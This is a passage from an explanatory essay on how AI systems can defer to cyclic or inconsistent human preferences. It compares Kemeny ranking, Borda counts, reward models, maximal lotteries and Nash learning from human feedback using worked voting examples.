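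To do this, the robot has to remember what it gave up. An assistant can't do this if it starts every conversation afresh, or if separate copies of it trade for the same user without sharing a record of their trades. A seller could take the sausage from one copy on Monday and sell it back to another on Tuesday.

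## Replacing human preferences with the nearest consistent ordering

An AI could adopt a complete ordering instead of leaving contested pairs unranked, though this would override at least one preference in every cycle. A natural aim is then to override as little as possible.

### Kemeny's rule

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a way to do this for a group. Take each possible ranking, go through the pairs of options, and count how many people disagree with the ranking about each pair. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total. For the 100 people who disagreed about policies A, B and C, the counts are:

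| Ranking | Disagree about A and B | Disagree about B and C | Disagree about A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 35 | 55 | 110 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 65 | 45 | 130 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 65 | 55 | 140 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 35 | 45 | 160 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 35 | 55 | 170 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 65 | 45 | 190 |

The rule chooses the ranking A, B, C, which overrides only the smallest of the three majorities, the 55 people who prefer C to A. If a majority prefers one option in every pair and these majorities form no cycle, the rule overrides none of them, because the ranking that follows them all has the fewest disagreements on every pair.

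By Arrow's theorem, the rule has to break one of his conditions, and it breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. It ranks A above C when policy B is on the list, but if B were removed it would rank C above A by 55 to 45, even though nobody had changed their mind about either.

H. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that the rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each person independently judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is more than a half. Each disagreement between people's judgments and a proposed ranking then multiplies the probability of seeing those judgments by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the one most likely to be correct. This reasoning suits 100 doctors judging which treatment works best much better than it suits 100 people with different values, for whom there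 may be no correct ranking.

For one person, the rule often fails to pick a single ranking. A robot could rank the pizza owner's options as sausage, plain, pineapple; as plain, pineapple, sausage; or as pineapple, sausage, plain. Each ranking keeps two of the owner's preferences and drops one, so they tie. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the forum writer niplav, measures how far a single agent's preferences are from a consistent ranking by counting how many preferences one has to add or delete to reach it. Across all possible patterns of preference among four options, including incomplete ones, an average of about 3.4 rankings tied for nearest. The average rose with the number of options.

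Finding even one nearest ranking can be slow. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program can avoid checking them all by finding the best order for small sets of options and building up to larger ones. With this method, 20 options require about a million sets, but 100 options still require about 10³⁰. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

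### Counting wins

The Borda count is much quicker to compute, because it only requires adding up how often each option beats the others. With no points for last place, A gets 80 + 45 = 125 points, C gets 90 and B gets 85. This again gives the order A, C, B, which overrides two majorities, while Kemeny's order overrides one.

Don Coppersmith and colleagues proved that the Borda count, which ranks options by their wins, produces at most five times the minimum disagreement by Kemeny's measure (cited in Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*). Here it produces 140 disagreements, and the minimum is 110.

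A related method, HodgeRank, also measures how much of people's preferences the ordering leaves out. Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published it in 2011. It splits the margins of victory into a part that a set of scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, choosing the scores whose differences best fit the margins by least squares. If everyone compares every pair, an option's score is its average margin, counting a margin of zero against itself. A beats B by 60 votes and loses to C by 10, so its score is (60 − 10 + 0)/3 = 16.7. C scores −6.7 and B scores −10.

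| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| C over A | 10 | −23.3 | 33.3 |

The scores give the same order as the Borda count, but they account for only 28% of the sum of the squared margins. The cycle accounts for the other 72%. Such a large share would be a good reason for an AI to consult people again before acting on the order. If the pizza owner's three preferences are equally strong, every score is zero and the cycle accounts for the whole sum.

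*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if no pair of options is tied, any majority cycle implies a cycle of just three options. So you can find out whether ten options contain a cycle by checking the 120 sets of three.

A model can also keep the cyclic part instead of discarding it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests this on sets of four AI responses. In each set, one response beats the other three, which form a cycle. Giving each response a single score can match at most five of the six pairwise comparisons. Models that could represent cycles first reached 75% accuracy by learning which response was best, then approached 100% as they learned the cycle. But when only the three responses in the cycle are available, an AI that has learned the cycle would still need another rule, such as a lottery, to choose among them.

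### Asking questions so that no cycle appears

Designers can also prevent cycles while collecting preferences. In 2022 Christoph Jansen and colleagues described procedures that use the transitive hull (or closure) of a person's answers. After each answer, the procedure adds every preference that follows by transitivity, and the person compares only the pairs that are still undecided.

Suppose the robot asks the pizza owner about sausage and plain, and then about plain and pineapple. It infers, without asking, that the owner prefers sausage to pineapple. The owner's answers are consistent, but the inference is false. If the robot had instead asked about pineapple and sausage, and then about sausage and plain, it would have falsely inferred that the owner prefers pineapple to plain.

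The same method can do worse with a group. If the 100 people vote on B against C and then on C against A, the method infers that B beats A, although 80 of them prefer A. Kemeny's rule would never drop the largest majority in this cycle, but this method drops whichever one it didn't measure. It also leaves no record of the cycle, so nobody looking at the data later can tell that it overrode anyone.

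*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment*, which shares a co-author, Jansen, with the elicitation work, argues for "prescriptive" alignment, in which designers build axioms into an AI instead of having it copy people's lapses. This is a fair argument for removing a cycle from the owner's preferences, but not for any particular way of removing it.

### What reward models do

Developers of language models already replace people's preferences with a consistent ordering when they train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response x to response y is

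P(x ≻ y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))),

where r(x) is the score of x and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

The formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of preferring x to y is r(x) − r(y). Around a cycle, these differences have to cancel:

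(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer each response to the next around a cycle of three. The odds are 2 to 1 at each step, so their logarithms add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, which is not zero, so no scores can match the odds. For the 100 people, the sum is 2.21. The sum can also differ from zero without a cycle, and then the scores get the size of some majorities wrong. With a cycle, they must also get the direction of at least one majority wrong.

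The best-fitting scores for the 100 people put A about 0.55 above B and 0.48 above C. They predict:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 65% | 48% |
| C over A | 55% | 38% |

Every prediction is about 17 percentage points too low. This error almost exactly matches HodgeRank's cyclic remainder of 33.3 votes, since a majority that wins by 33.3 votes has 16.7 people more than half. The order is again A, C, B.

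Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted order is the Borda order if training compares every pair equally often, has unlimited data and can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a response's average predicted chance of beating the others must equal its actual average. If the prediction for C were too low, raising C's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the responses by their actual averages, which is the Borda order.

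The next stage of training can turn a modest lead into near certainty. In an idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the model gives each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the three policies were responses that started out equally likely and β were 10, the model would give A about 99% of the time, even though 55 of the 100 people prefer C to A.

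This method also overrides majorities where there is no cycle to repair. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, but red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model favours red. Kemeny's rule would choose the majority's ranking, which contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons, while any ranking with red first contradicts at least 5.

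Choosing red is defensible because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over those with narrow majority support and strong opposition. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness. A more serious problem is that a reward model doesn't capture how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most customers but leaves some poorer ones without information they need to pay for college.

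*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the labellers may also be contractors who don't represent the public. In that case, even a perfect method would find the ordering nearest to the contractors' preferences rather than the public's.

### Which comparisons the model sees

The Borda result holds only if the training data cover every pair equally often. Otherwise, the scores depend on which pairs people compared, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows with a majority cycle. In an extreme case, the data from the 100 people cover only A against B and B against C, and the fitted order is A, B, C. If the data instead cover only B against C and C against A, the order is B, C, A, which puts A last even though A beats B by the largest majority in the cycle. These gaps in the data have the same effect as the questions that the transitive-hull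 procedure leaves out, though the gaps may be unintentional.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, adding a slightly worse copy of C moved C to first place in the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues expect this to be common with language models, because a model can word one answer in many ways, and how many of those versions end up in the data may depend on chance in sampling. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have shown that suitable weights in training can make the scores robust to such copies.

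The number of people who label each comparison also affects the result. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward models work well in practice if they so often break rules that voting theorists consider important. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair, which they consider typical because a second would double the cost. Each comparison then has one winner. If the answers form a consistent ranking of n responses, the first has n − 1 wins, the second has n − 2, and so on, and the fitted scores therefore recover the ranking. If one response beats all the others, it gets the highest score even when the rest form a cycle.

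This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose we pick one of the 100 people at random to judge A against B, another to judge B against C, and a third to judge C against A. The chance that the three answers form a cycle is

0.8 × 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.45 ≈ 32%.

In that case all three policies get the same score. Otherwise the answers form a ranking, and the reward model recovers it, but the ranking depends on who was picked. The person judging A against B has a 20% chance of being in the minority who prefer B. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts would probably average out some of this randomness, but averaging also brings it closer to the Borda count, which Xiao and colleagues' result was supposed to avoid.

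Xiao and colleagues also show that a reward model can fail to respect unanimity under their assumption. If the pizza owner is the only labeller, every available answer favours sausage over plain, but the model gives both the same score and so represents a person with three strict preferences as indifferent.

When several people label each pair of responses, Xiao and colleagues recommend training the model on the pair's majority vote. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority (the Copeland rule). If each labeller has a consistent ranking, this method respects unanimous preferences, follows the majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking, and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce labels to a majority vote. But for the 100 people, each policy wins one majority vote and loses one,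 so all three tie. The same 100 people's preferences can therefore give the AI the order A, C, B or no order at all, depending on how the developer processes them, and neither result matches the Kemeny order.

### How likely majority cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also estimates how often reward models will face majority cycles. Suppose that at least three labellers each rank n responses at random. The probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is then at least

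1 − c₁exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches 1 quickly as the number of responses grows, even if the number of labellers stays at three. (Dong and colleagues cite the result as one about a growing number of annotators, but n counts responses.)

The proof also covers the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each person builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response with a probability proportional to its popularity. But the proof requires that the most popular response be at most a fixed number of times as popular as the least popular one, however many responses there are, and that everyone draw their ranking from the same distribution. Neither assumption is very realistic, because many possible responses to a question are nonsense that nobody would rank highly, and people who share values tend to agree more than chance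 would suggest.

With few responses, cycles are much rarer even in theory. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing people among the six rankings produced a cycle.

A cycle also does little harm if it doesn't involve the best response, because an AI that only has to give the best response can ignore it. In the paper's example, three of four responses form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. However, under the same assumptions, the chance that any response beats all the others also tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many responses make such a winner about a tenth as likely.

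### When the scores have to follow a formula

The discussion so far has assumed that a reward model can give each response any score. In practice, the model calculates scores from features of the responses, so that it can score new ones, and this limits the rankings it can produce. In a simple case from Nasipuri and colleagues, three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the score is a multiple of that feature. The model can then rank the responses only by increasing or decreasing feature value, which rules out four of the six possible rankings.

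This limit can lead a model to override a preference that everyone shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which score a response by a fixed weighted sum of its features. Their result covers Bradley-Terry training and a wide range of similar methods.

We can illustrate their construction with two features, length and politeness. Two-thirds of labellers value both equally, and the other third only want short responses. Three responses have the following features:

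| Response | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks them in the order shown, and the smaller group reverses it. Because the two rankings are exact opposites, the best fit makes the gap between the first and second scores equal to the gap between the second and third. The first gap comes from one unit of length, and the second from one unit of length and one of politeness. They can be equal only if politeness has a weight of zero, so the model learns to rank by length alone.

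Now suppose each response has a near-copy, and the copy of the third is slightly shorter and more polite, with length −0.01 and politeness 0.02 on the same scale. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, the larger because the gain in politeness outweighs the loss of length, and the smaller because the copy is shorter. But the model still ranks almost entirely by length, so it gives the copy a lower score than the original. This comparison barely affects training, because the two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the training loss.

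Ge and colleagues propose filling the ranking from the top instead of choosing the weights that minimise errors. For each position, their method tries responses in order of how many others they beat by majority vote, and accepts the first one that a linear model can place there without breaking any unanimous preference. The resulting ranking matches the majority preferences whenever those form a ranking that a linear model can produce.

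Modern reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this flexibility doesn't guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network of any fixed width, provided that the network's parameters have a suitable limit. Their polynomial example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The failure therefore takes more responses when the model is more flexible, but a language model can easily generate enough of them.

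Their more practical remedy is to choose the comparisons carefully. If the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly, and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart, a linear model respects unanimity under some further assumptions. In the example, this would stop long-versus-short comparisons from outweighing those about politeness. But the model can still contradict majority preferences, even when those preferences are consistent with one another.

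A large group of labellers will rarely all agree, so unanimity will rarely apply to them. Hollender and Kraiczy instead apply it to AI systems that learn from a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with each principle acting as a voter. If unanimity fails, the model can prefer a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative, which is much harder to excuse than siding with one group of people over another.

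Nasipuri and colleagues take the most direct approach. They require the scores to respect unanimous and majority preferences, and find the smallest departure from a linear model that makes this possible. Each response's score is adjusted separately. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it but keeps every unanimous preference. For the 100 people, dropping the narrowest majority would produce Kemeny's ordering of A, B, C.

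But the adjustments apply only to responses in the training data, so the model has to score new responses without them. A second version of the method therefore also penalises errors made by the linear part alone. On a data set of real preferences, this version violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear reward model.

### Cycles in real training data

There is little direct evidence of how often people's comparisons of AI responses form cycles, partly because of how developers collect the comparisons. Many public data sets contain only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. When OpenAI trained an earlier model, it gave labellers between four and nine responses to rank. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, but a ranking can't contain a cycle even if the labeller's preferences do.

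Some developers treat cycles as a practical problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system for cleaning preference data that looks for cycles and compares them with a reward model checked against human judgments. It then corrects the conflicting comparisons or gives them less weight. The paper reports that its cleaned labels agree with human judgments 84% of the time on subjective questions, compared with 76% for ordinary human labels, but not how many cycles there were. The method can't identify genuine cycles, because a reward model's rankings can't contain a cycle and so will always conflict with at least one of the comparisons that form it.

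Other evidence is less direct. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge for language models. But the "voters" are measures such as accuracy and speed, which rank the models being tested, and a subject counts if any three measures produce a cycle among any three models. This is weak evidence about people's preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also uses artificial cycles, which it creates by taking responses rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and switching from one quality to another between comparisons.

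Dong and colleagues come closer with three sets of real preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. They divide a reward model's errors into those that arise because the model can't distinguish some options, and those that arise because giving each option a single score can't fit the preferences among the options it can distinguish. As they let the model make finer distinctions, the first part of the error shrank and the second grew, so an intermediate level of detail often worked best. The second part includes cycles, but also consistent majorities whose sizes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't measure how common cycles are.

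A reward model can appear to have resolved inconsistent preferences by ignoring details. If it can't distinguish plain pizza from pineapple pizza, it won't detect a preference cycle that involves both, and it will choose the right one only by luck.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest making conflicts more visible by using reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some labellers had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless, with no record in the training data of which standard each labeller had used. The ranges showed where the two standards conflicted. A developer could use them to find responses whose average score hides a disagreement, and then decide how to settle it instead of leaving that to the training method.

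### Why the nearest ordering may be the wrong one

All of these methods measure how far an ordering departs from people's preferences, but the size of a change doesn't show whether those people would accept it. The self-torturer, for example, prefers each setting of his electric device from 1 to 1,000 to the one below it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Dropping any one of these 1,001 preferences breaks the cycle, so 1,001 orderings are equally near to his preferences, and each puts a different setting first.

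One of these orderings puts his sensible stopping point of 15 first, followed by 14, 13 and so on down to 0, then 1,000, 999 and so on down to 16. An AI following it would choose the unbearable agony of 1,000 over setting 16, because the ordering keeps all but one of his stated preferences. Weighting his preferences by strength, as HodgeRank does, doesn't help much. If he prefers 0 to 1,000 even slightly more strongly than he prefers each single step, HodgeRank puts 0 first and ranks the rest in order of increasing pain. If he prefers it slightly less strongly, the order reverses, so neither case puts an intermediate setting first.

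Minimal change is easier to defend for a group than for one person. The 55 people whom Kemeny's rule overrides can at least be told that any other ordering would have meant more total disagreement, and people who accept majority voting already accept this kind of reason. It doesn't apply to one person with circular preferences, because there is no minority to outvote. Young's argument would apply if the cycle came from random mistakes, but then asking the person again would be better than counting disagreements.

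A reader's comment on niplav's post objects that such conflicts should be resolved using people's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences), and "not solely in the simplest way". niplav also asks whether adding a preference that someone never had is a bigger change than deleting one that they did. Using a measure of distance to answer that requires an assumption about what matters to the person. The pizza owner might be happy to drop the preference for pineapple over sausage, and able to say why, but the robot would have to ask to find out.

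## Choosing by lottery when preferences cycle

Whichever policy an AI picks for the 100 people, a majority would rather have one of the others. The AI could pick by lottery, with the probabilities set so that no single policy or other lottery would beat it on average. The AI would then have a rule for choosing among the three policies without ranking them.

### The maximal lottery

In a hypothetical game, two players each name a policy without knowing the other's choice. The player whose policy the majority prefers scores its margin of victory, which is 60 for A over B, 30 for B over C and 10 for C over A. The other player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

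A player who always names A loses 10 points a round to an opponent who names C, and sticking to B or C fails in the same way. The safe plan is to randomise so that the opponent has nothing to exploit. If a player names the policies with probabilities a, b and c, their average score is

- 10c − 60b against A,
- 60a − 30c against B,
- 30b − 10a against C.

All three scores are zero when a is 30%, b is 10% and c is 60%. Against A, for instance, the score is 10 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.1 = 0. An opponent who also randomises can't do better, because the score is then an average of these zeros. If both players use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing their plan, so the game is in equilibrium. The probabilities form a maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984.

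In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C is the most likely choice because only B beats it, and choosing B is risky because it loses to A by 60. The Borda and Kemeny methods use the same majorities, but Borda ranks C second and Kemeny ranks it last.

A maximal lottery always exists, and there is usually only one. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, because a player who names it never loses. An option that loses to everything in the cycle gets none. For the pizza owner, a robot using this rule would serve sausage, plain and pineapple each a third of the time, and would never serve the burnt pizza.

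The lottery is also less vulnerable to decoys. Under the Borda count, a developer could move C into first place by adding D, a slightly worse copy of C. The lottery gives D no probability and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery's result. If two answers are exactly tied and somebody adds a rewording of the first that beats both by 51% to 49%, the rewording gets all the probability.

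The lottery can also make a policy less likely to be chosen when people rank it higher. Suppose 30 people rank the policies A, B, C, another 25 rank them B, C, A, another 30 rank them C, A, B, and the last 15 rank them B, A, C. The margins are 20 for A over B, 40 for B over C and 10 for C over A, which gives A a probability of 40/70, or 57%. Now the last 15 people switch to preferring A to B. A's lead over B grows to 50 and the other margins stay the same, but A's probability falls to 40%, which is hard to describe as deferring to those 15 people. Only C gains, rising from 29% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

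### Training a language model to play the game

A language model gives each possible response some probability, so it can directly represent a lottery over responses. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed training a model towards the equilibrium of this game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the goal to slightly earlier theoretical work.

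The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a single score for each response, these estimates can form a cycle. They also depend less on which pairs people happened to compare. The goal of training is a language model whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any rival model.

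*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the result is the maximal lottery, provided that ties count as half a win. If the share of people who prefer one response exceeds the share who prefer another by m, the first response wins with probability (1 + m)/2, so the best strategy for margins is also the best for win probabilities. When people can't choose between two responses and pick one at random, each response gets half of those picks on average, as the proof requires. Forced choices therefore do less damage here than when an AI treats every reversal as an error.

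Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single model can play both sides of the game because the game is symmetric. In each round of their method, self-play preference optimisation, the model produces several responses to a prompt. A preference model or a person compares the responses in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

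Suppose the possible responses are the three policies and the model mostly answers A. C then wins most often, so training shifts the model towards C, then towards B, and then back to A. The model may keep cycling, but Swamy and colleagues prove that with a suitable learning rule, the average of all its versions approaches the equilibrium.

Storing many versions of a large language model is expensive, so Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest version converges by itself. The model plays against a blend of itself and the original model, and pays a penalty for moving away from the original. After T rounds, its distance from the target is at most

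8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where τ is the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The target here is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, which can differ from the maximal lottery. A penalty ten times weaker brings the target closer to the lottery, but the same guarantee then takes about 100 times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that the model can set the probability of each response separately, which a real language model can't do.

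### Comparisons with reward models

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes an experiment in which copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, learned from 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour. When the preferences formed a cycle, the copy trained by self-play named each of the three colours about 33% of the time. The copy trained with a reward model named green every time, although nothing in the preferences favoured green.

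In the earlier example where three out of five people put blue first, self-play produced blue and the reward-model copy produced red. When the experimenters removed green, the least popular colour, the reward-model copy switched to blue. These results confirm the theory's predictions, but the task was easy. There were only three possible answers, and self-play had access to the share of comparisons each colour won, so it didn't have to learn a preference model.

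Swamy and colleagues got similar results in simulated control tasks. When they combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, self-play consistently reached the equilibrium, while training with a reward model always ended with a single fixed behaviour.

The evidence from ordinary language tasks is weaker. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat a reward-model baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, while plain self-play won 48.9%. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that one method is better, since the two approaches rely on different learned models and they had not tuned the settings closely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) tuned each algorithm separately and got somewhat different results.

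The judge's preferences among the trained models also contain a small cycle. A model averaged over its own training beat the reward-model baseline with 51.0%, the baseline beat the self-play model with 51.1%, and the self-play model beat the averaged one with 51.2%. Margins this small could easily be due to chance.

### Fair shares

Munos and colleagues argue that a lottery represents a divided population better than a single winner does. In their example, three groups each have one strict preference among three responses, and these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 35%, 35% and 30% of the population, the lottery gives the responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. Training with a reward model instead produces the same response every time, and a small change in group sizes can change which one.

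That advantage disappears when there is no cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) that if 51% of people prefer x to y, both methods choose x every time and the other 49% get nothing. If the 51% mildly wanted an AI to hurt the 49%, the lottery would choose that with certainty.

Kim and colleagues propose a different standard, population-proportional alignment, which requires each option's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. No rule can always meet this standard and also give a Condorcet winner all the probability. If 51% of people like one option best and 49% like another best, the first is the Condorcet winner, but the second must still get some probability.

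Their own method sets an upper limit on how many people could have each option as their favourite. Only 20 of the 100 people prefer B to A, so B can be the favourite of at most 20. Similarly, A can be the favourite of at most 45, because only 45 prefer it to C, and C of at most 35, because only 35 prefer it to B. These limits add up to 100, so they must be the true numbers. The method gives each option a probability in proportion to its limit: 45% for A, 20% for B and 35% for C. The maximal lottery gives C 60%, although C is the favourite of only 35 people and the largest group, of 45, ranks it last.

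The limits usually add up to more than 100%, and the method is then only approximately proportional. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films:

| Method | Wins against a random film | Lowest share of its due that any film got |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 49% |

A film's due is the share of people who put it first. The win rate favours the reward model, because a film's Borda score is its win rate against random rivals. Nash learning was harder to manipulate than the reward model. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by about 1.2 percentage points on average under Nash learning, compared with 6.1 under the reward model.

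Being proportional may reduce performance less in other settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for simulated groups that preferred different writing styles, their proportional method won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 84.8% for a standard method. They didn't include Nash learning in that test.

Halpern and colleagues give another argument for the maximal lottery, based on total utility. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people pick the response they like better. When η is large, a reward model can achieve as little as about 1/η of the best possible total, or possibly less. The lottery guarantees about 2/η, and no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee more. Still, if η is 20, the lottery guarantees only about a tenth of the best possible total.

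### Whether the lottery defers

A maximal lottery satisfies top-choice deference on the full menu, because it always selects an option that beats every other if there is one. It also respects unanimity, since it never selects an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. But it doesn't satisfy pairwise deference when preferences cycle. In the cycle here, it gives C twice the probability of A, and A three times the probability of B. If we read those probabilities as a ranking, C is above B, even though 65 people prefer B to C.

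If the AI held a new lottery for each menu, it would satisfy top-choice deference on every menu. But no coherent ordering could produce its choices, as with the robot that followed the pizza owner's favourites. The AI would never choose A when only A and C are available, yet it would choose A 30% of the time when B is also available.

The AI's preferences over lotteries are also incoherent if it ranks one lottery above another when the first wins on average. Choosing A for certain is itself a lottery, and so is choosing B or C, so the original cycle remains. The maximal lottery adds another inconsistency because it ties with A, B and C. A coherent AI would therefore have to be indifferent among all three policies, but this one prefers A to B.

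*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that gets around Arrow's theorem. It cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that, under certain assumptions, only one rule satisfies unanimity and independence while treating everyone equally. The proof avoids Arrow's result by giving up coherent output, in that the rule's output doesn't have to be transitive. It only has to meet weaker conditions, such as convexity, which says that if lottery p is better than q, any mixture of the two is also better than q. These conditions ensure that some lottery is unbeaten, so the AI always has something to choose.

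This way of comparing lotteries also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose someone's utilities for sausage, plain and pineapple are 10, 9 and 0. They would rather have plain for certain than a 60% chance of sausage and a 40% chance of pineapple, because the gamble's expected utility is only 6. But the gamble beats plain by this method, because it gives them something better than plain 60% of the time.

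### One person's lottery

A lottery makes more sense for a group than for the pizza owner, because over many decisions it can give each faction its way some of the time. The owner has no rival to share with, and would still prefer another pizza to whichever one arrives. Randomising stops the robot's designer from favouring one topping, but it doesn't stop the seller with the one-cent swaps. When there are only two pizzas to choose from, the lottery always picks the preferred one, so a robot that ran a new lottery for each offer would accept every swap. If it ran one lottery and kept the result, it would have to refuse swaps that the owner wanted.

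If a person's answers only appear to cycle, choosing by lottery discards useful information. The adviser who chose meeting places according to where she was teaching had a consistent ranking each day. A lottery based on her pooled answers would pick each place with a probability of one-third, whereas an AI that asked where she was teaching could pick her favourite every time.

The self-torturer would do much worse. If his only preferences are the 1,001 that form his cycle, the maximal lottery gives every setting the same probability, so there is a 98% chance that it picks one above his sensible stopping point of 15. The lottery helps even less when preferences change with wording. If someone chooses the sure programme under one description and the risky one under the other, and the two answers count equally, the margin between the programmes is zero. Every lottery over them is then maximal,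 including one that always picks the programme the AI's designer prefers.

### When the stakes are high

When a language model answers the same question thousands of times, the main effect of a lottery is that different people get different answers. Nobody is much worse off if those answers are summaries of the French Revolution. But if the question is whether to have an operation, two patients in the same condition could get opposite advice because of a random number.

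A large decision that happens only once is harder still to justify in this way. If the 100 people are choosing a tax system, the lottery has a 10% chance of giving them B, although 80 of them would rather have A. After the draw, there is always a majority for some other policy, with 55 people against A, 80 against B or 65 against C. The average is

0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.6 × 65 = 63.5.

If the AI chose A, only 55 people would prefer the strongest alternative. The lottery is unbeaten only before anyone knows the result, so its appeal depends on whether people consider the draw fair and accept its result. Since a majority would vote to overturn any result, an AI that kept deferring to the majority would have to hold the draw again.

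## Deferring to corrected, reflective or higher-order preferences

Partial rankings, nearest orderings and lotteries all take the preferences people express today as given. An AI could instead defer to the preferences people would have if they were better informed, had reflected for longer or were closer to the people they want to be, in the hope that these preferences contain no cycle.

Write x ≻* y when a corrected Harriet strictly prefers x to y. The new condition is

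x ≻* y implies x ≻ₐ y.

Deferring to Harriet's corrected preferences is pairwise deference with those preferences in place of her actual ones, so a coherent AI can do it if and only if the corrected preferences are acyclic. But unless we restrict what counts as a correction, every coherent AI defers in this sense, because we can describe whatever ranking the AI already has as the one Harriet would hold after correction.

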